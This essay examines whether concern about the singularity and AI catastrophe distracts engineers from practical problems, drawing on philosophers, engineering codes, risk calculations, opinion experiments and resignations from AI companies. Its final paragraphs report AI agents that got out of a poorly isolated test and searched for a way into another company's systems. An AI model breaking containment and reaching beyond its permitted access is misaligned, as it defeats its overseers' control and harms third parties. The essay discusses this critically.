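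Nordmann mainly criticizes an error in reasoning that he calls the "if and then" syndrome. A writer starts by saying that if people ever learn to stop ageing, they will have to ask whether withholding the treatment is murder. That is true and does no harm. But the writer then drops the "if" and treats anyone who doubts that the research will succeed as an accomplice to murder. This turns a remote possibility into a duty to act today, although nobody has shown that the possibility is likely. Nordmann criticizes people who condemn such futures as well as people who welcome them, because both groups make the futures seem more credible.

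He prefers the way people dealt with global warming. Governments and the public first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it, rather than starting with the ethics of living under water. By that standard, there was little reason in 2007 to plan for an intelligence explosion. There is more reason now because METR's finding at Anthropic, if it is right, describes a trend that already exists.

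One of Nordmann's examples is less convincing now than when he wrote it. Bostrom had written that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could well be false, so it was important to consider the alternative. Nordmann likened this to the tactics of creationists, who ask biologists for absolute proof and treat its absence as a point in their favour. He said Bostrom had moved from a lack of certainty to equal probability. But Bostrom had only asked people to consider the possibility, and human-level AI by the 2040s or 2050s now gets even odds in the main surveys of experts. A rule against giving attention to incredible futures depends on people judging correctly which futures are incredible.

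Nordmann's 2008 article describes how speculation could redirect research as well as debate. A project on brain implants, for instance, needs electronics engineers, physiologists and cognitive scientists, who can't check each other's claims and badly want to believe them. So "modest researchers recruit one another into immodest funding schemes." This is plausible, and it would be the kind of displacement Horgan's argument depends on, but Nordmann gives no figures for how much money or time was diverted.

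In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that if ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, science would advance without ethical guidance, and some of the most important ethical projects would become impossible. She considered the issue of speculation a distraction. In her view, people should concentrate on whatever is most valuable, which can mean preparing for an unlikely event if the damage would be severe enough.

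Roache is right that low probability alone is no reason to ignore something. But her rule requires estimates of how likely the event is and how much preparation would help, and these are rarely available for speculative scenarios. Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, later took a position between the two. He accepts that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies, provided people are clear about what they know, but he classes reflection on it as exploratory philosophy and never as applied ethics. An engineer could accept that and still want to know when exploration should give way to design rules, and a reasonable answer is once there is a system to test.

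In his 2015 essay *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that alarm about the singularity distracts people from a nearer disaster that could happen without further breakthroughs in theory. In a passage from his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, quoted by Philosophy Break, he says he isn't worried about superintelligent agents enslaving humanity, but sees less dramatic and much more likely scenarios that "call for immediate action". WNYC's *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?* summarizes his view as a fear that people will come to depend too much on machines.

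As a remedy, Dennett wanted the law to treat it as fraud when a system's makers, including its engineers, deliberately conceal the gaps in its competence. His two dangers are also less separate than he suggested, because people who have handed their decisions to machines they don't understand would struggle to take those decisions back. Reducing that dependence would therefore help in either scenario.

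Don Howard, who writes on the ethics of technology, thinks obsession with an AI apocalypse draws attention away from the present problems of autonomous weapons, predictive policing, unemployment and surveillance. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argues that people overestimate the danger of an AI that sets its own goals and massively underestimate the danger of algorithms already in use, such as those that recognize faces or set insurance terms. Both may be right that these problems are neglected, but neither shows that interest in superintelligence is the cause.

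### Aaronson's division of labour

One of Aaronson's reasons for not working on the singularity, given in *The Singularity Is Far*, comes from his experience in theoretical computer science. Researchers there can often state a problem perfectly but have no idea how to solve it, so they learn to look for an easier question that they would have to answer first anyway. He thought "How can we build a human-level AI?" was a problem of this kind and said that, if forced to guess, he would say solving it would take many centuries or even millennia.

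His other main reason was comparative advantage. He saw nothing wrong with a few people devoting their lives to the singularity, just as a few should perhaps worry about asteroid collisions. But he thought everyone else had less need to work on it, because some clever people already were and there was little worth saying about it yet. This is a better argument than Horgan's, because it depends on how useful one more person would be and doesn't require the singularity to be a fantasy.

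Aaronson also suggested that it might be reasonable to bring the Enlightenment to the rest of the world before uploading anyone's brain. Mitchell Porter, a reader, objected that humanity can't wait until everyone's well-being is secure before dealing with advanced technology. He thought people should divide the labour, each asking what matters most and where they could best contribute. Both men allowed for specialists but differed over how many the subject needed, which depends on how close the technology is.

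Aaronson changed his mind about that. In a blog post from Donald Trump's first term, he still considered authoritarianism, climate change and nuclear war by far the most urgent challenges, but he no longer put AI "too far behind that other stuff." In 2022 he took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. His best-known project there was a way to hide a statistical signal in a language model's output, so that a checker could later tell that a machine had written it. The method was meant to help detect cheating and propaganda, which were already problems, but tracking what machines produce would also be useful with much stronger systems.

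### What the codes of ethics require

Horgan addressed engineers as a profession, and professional societies have written codes on what their members owe the public. The table compares the current codes of the IEEE, the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM).

| | Public safety | Honest claims | Foreseeable harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | Put the public's safety, health and welfare first | Be honest and realistic in claims and estimates based on available data | Promptly disclose factors that might endanger the public or the environment |
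| NSPE | Put the public's safety, health and welfare first | Make public statements only in an objective and truthful way | If overruled when life or property is in danger, notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority |
| ACM | Treat the public good as the central concern | Disclose a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems | Analyse possible risks, and keep reassessing systems whose future risks nobody can reliably predict, or don't deploy them |

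None of these codes specifies which problems engineers should work on. The NSPE encourages its members to work for the well-being of their communities, and the ACM encourages volunteer work, but an engineer who spends a whole career on lift motors breaks no rule. Horgan is therefore asking for more than professional duty requires. He is making a moral appeal to talented people, which applies equally to doctors and accountants.

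The rule about honest claims is more relevant to the singularity. An engineer who presents a 2045 singularity as the result of a law isn't being realistic about the available data, and neither is one who assures the public that nothing of the kind can happen. Company heads who announced in 2026 that the singularity had arrived, without defining it, would have had trouble meeting the rule. But many of them aren't engineers, and none of these codes binds people outside the organization that wrote it. Most programmers don't need a licence to work, so they would seldom lose their jobs even for a clear breach.

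It is harder to say whether the duty to prevent harm covers a very unlikely catastrophe. The IEEE's wording, factors that "might endanger" the public, sets no minimum probability. Engineers often design for rare events. The Dutch government long required the sea defences of its most populous provinces to withstand a storm with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any year. But Dutch engineers could estimate that chance from tide records and a good understanding of storms, whereas nobody has a comparable record of superintelligent machines.

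The 1986 breakup of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which killed its crew of seven, shows what can go wrong when such estimates differ. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) retells how Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, a contractor, had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail. On the eve of the launch, they spent hours arguing for a delay. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, then gave way when NASA officials objected.

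NASA's management estimated the risk of catastrophic failure on a shuttle flight at 1 in 100,000. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, they put it at about 1 in 100. Two of the 135 shuttle missions ended in disaster, so the engineers were far closer. They had no long record of launches, but they knew how the parts worked. AI researchers understand their systems much less well than the engineer Roger Boisjoly understood the seals on the shuttle's boosters, so there is reason to treat both their warnings and their reassurances as rough estimates.

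### A rare disaster and a common one

Price draws a general rule from such cases, which he calls "big bang, low bar": the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. Price argues that anyone who dismisses a risk to the whole species has to be extremely sure, so the burden of proof falls on them.

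Nordmann had complained about this reversal of the burden of proof. He thought a person who wanted public attention for a future danger should have to produce evidence for it, as climate scientists did. The two positions are easier to reconcile if one asks what the warning is supposed to justify. A small probability of danger is enough to justify spending an hour checking whether the danger is real, but it may not be enough to justify moving thousands of engineers to a new problem, because they would have to stop other work.

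A calculation can show when the probability of an AI catastrophe is too small to justify working on it instead of a practical problem. Suppose a thousand engineers can spend the next ten years either on road safety or on preventing an AI catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, or 12 million in ten years. Suppose also that the engineers would reduce either danger by one-thousandth. If they worked on road safety, they would save 12,000 lives. If they worked on AI, the average number of lives saved would be 8 million multiplied by the probability that the catastrophe would otherwise happen in those ten years.

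| Probability of the catastrophe | Lives saved on average by the AI work | Compared with road safety |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800,000 | 67 times as many |
| 1% | 80,000 | About 7 times as many |
| 0.15% | 12,000 | The same |
| 0.01% | 800 | One-fifteenth as many |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.8 | Almost none |

On these assumptions, the engineers should choose AI if the probability is above 0.15% and road safety if it is below. Many AI researchers in the surveys give probabilities far above that, though usually without a deadline. Someone who agrees with Horgan that the singularity is a fantasy would give a figure far below it. The two sides could therefore give the engineers opposite advice even if they shared every moral value.

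The assumption of equal effectiveness is the weakest part of the calculation. Engineers know that seat belts, crash barriers and lower speeds save lives, and can count how many. Nobody has shown that any particular piece of AI safety research makes a catastrophe less likely. If the AI work were only a hundredth as effective as the road work, the break-even probability would rise from 0.15% to 15%. But the calculation leaves out people not yet born, and counting even a few future generations would lower the break-even probability. The answer also depends on how many people already work on each problem, because the first hundred specialists are likely to achieve more per person than the next ten thousand.

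Price suggests commercial aviation as a comparison for how safe AI ought to be. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one accident in 10 million flights, which he offers as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. That limit may be a good target for people who build such systems, but a risk that small would be far too low to justify engineers leaving other work. The expected loss would be 800 lives, which is how many people die in road crashes in about six hours.

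Howard rejects all reasoning from tiny risks, because every innovation carries some minute chance of an unimagined disaster. If a large enough disaster could outweigh any improbability, nobody could invent anything. Philosophers call this kind of demand Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven justifies belief in God. Price accepts the point in general but says it doesn't apply to AI, since the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny. That answer is fair if the experts' figures deserve some trust. Anyone who doubts them should say what figure to use instead, and being sure that it is below 0.15% also requires a good deal of confidence.

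### Kurzweil and the Grand Challenges

In February 2008, four months before *IEEE Spectrum* published its special report, the US National Academy of Engineering announced 14 "Grand Challenges for Engineering" for the 21st century. Most would have fit on Horgan's list of worthy tasks. These included cheap solar energy, clean water, better medicines, sounder city infrastructure and the prevention of nuclear terror. The academy also listed better virtual reality and reverse-engineering the brain, two of Kurzweil's favourite subjects.

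Kurzweil was one of 18 members of the committee that chose the challenges. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, chaired it, and the other members included the geneticist Craig Venter, Google's co-founder Larry Page and the atmospheric chemist Mario Molina. Kurzweil's membership doesn't show that he put the brain on the list, which did not include the singularity itself. The academy also gave practical reasons for including the brain, such as treating neurological disease and making better prostheses. That kind of research has led to implants that now let some paralysed people produce speech.

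Kurzweil used the occasion to make a forecast about solar energy, one of the practical goals. He told reporters that its use was doubling every two years, would therefore grow a thousandfold in twenty years, and would then meet all of the world's energy needs.

He was nearly right about the growth. Solar panels produced about 12 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2008 and more than 2,000 in 2024, doubling roughly every two years and two months. Energy agencies at the time expected far less. But a thousand times the 2008 figure is only 12,000 terawatt-hours, well under half the electricity the world used in 2024 and a much smaller share of all its energy. In 2024 solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, so it can't plausibly meet every energy need by 2028.

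Kurzweil's work on the committee is still awkward for Horgan's argument. He was the best-known believer in the singularity, and his belief in exponential growth made him more optimistic than most energy experts about a technology that addresses climate change. He was interested in both the singularity and a practical problem, though one person's example doesn't prove that the two interests usually go together.

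### Whether one worry displaces another

The missing premise in Horgan's argument is a claim about cause and effect, so researchers can test it. The best test so far concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The experiments took place in 2024, with 3,000 participants in the United States in February, 1,500 each in the United States and Britain in May, and another 4,800 in the United States in June.

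Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from AI's immediate harms. In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated various risks. If warnings about extinction do distract people, those who read them should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did.

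| Effect of the extinction headlines on ratings of | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The asterisks mark results that were not statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. The only result that fits the distraction theory is a fall of 0.42 points in the expected impact of immediate harm, which narrowly missed significance and didn't recur in the June experiment. On average, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

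This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about whether the two kinds of harm compete for limited attention, because participants could give both the highest score. A foundation can't give the same million dollars to two projects, and an engineer can't spend the same afternoon on both. Participants also answered soon after reading, so we can't tell from the experiments what effect years of such headlines would have.

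In a summary of the study for the University of Zurich, Hoes wrote only that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far when it treats the study as showing that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Critics such as Nordmann were also talking about research money and the work of professionals, which Hoes and Gilardi did not measure.

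Some specialists believe that talk of superintelligence distracts from practical problems. In an interview study, *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one participant said that vivid stories about superintelligence are very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. This is an informed impression that isn't based on measurement.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason to doubt that extinction warnings crowd out much public action. It argues that these warnings have not produced sustained mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death and partly because the warnings don't connect with their own lives. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people, and they say concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Most of the researchers work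 for campaigning or policy organizations, so they have a professional interest in finding better messages. If they are right, the warnings have probably taken little energy from campaigns about present harms, and have also done little to prevent the catastrophe they describe.

Researchers could study funding by comparing grants for work on algorithmic bias, privacy and AI accidents before and after the surge of extinction warnings in 2023, and checking whether they grew more slowly than grants for other computing research. They could study engineers' time by asking people who moved into AI safety what they did before and what they would otherwise be doing. Horgan's missing premise would be false for these people if most had come from advertising or finance, but he would have a point if most had come from vaccine research or clean energy.

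### Warnings from inside the companies

Since 2008, engineers who build AI have joined the people who worry about runaway AI, and some have resigned. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent systems, left the company in 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken second place to products. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, left the same year and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

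In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Perrigo (2026) wrote in *The AI Tipping Point* that the resignation had drawn attention to AI safety. NDTV reported that Coxon had warned that AI could kill all humans and had left before his shares vested. Employees have also written joint letters, most recently "Pacing the Frontier", whose title refers to the speed at which companies develop the most advanced systems.

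An engineer who gives up money to issue a warning isn't doing it for profit, whereas a company head who makes an announcement before a share sale may be. But a sincere warning can still be wrong, and people who resign are a self-selected group. Thousands of their colleagues stayed, some because they disagreed and others, no doubt, because they thought they could do more good from inside.

These warnings fit the codes of ethics better than Horgan's appeal does. The NSPE tells engineers whose judgement has been overruled to notify an appropriate authority, and the IEEE tells them to disclose dangers promptly. Such an authority is hard to find in AI. Price noted in 2024 that NASA had people whose job was to weigh Boisjoly's advice, though they did it badly, while AI had no equivalent institution. Outside reviewers such as METR now do part of that job, but they see only what a company chooses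 to show them and can't stop a release.

A 2024 letter is also evidence that engineers don't have to choose strictly between present and future problems. In it, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to protect people who raise concerns. They named dangers ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to the loss of control over autonomous systems. The protections they wanted would help an engineer who had found a biased hiring tool as much as one who feared human extinction.

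Some critics object that talk of rogue machines hides ordinary engineering failures. Crowcroft, for example, blamed the break-in at Hugging Face on careless isolation of the test. The objection is partly about responsibility, because if a company says that its AI escaped, the public pictures a cunning machine and may not ask who configured the network, who checked it and why the alarm came late. Engineers have known for decades how to isolate a dangerous test, and the IEEE, in its code, expects them to acknowledge and correct their errors.

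But poor isolation explains only why the agents could get out, not why they searched for a way into another company's systems. Ordinary software in a badly isolated test does not do that. Engineers would have to repair the network and address the agents' behaviour to fix the whole fault, and neither of these practical tasks requires a belief in the singularity.
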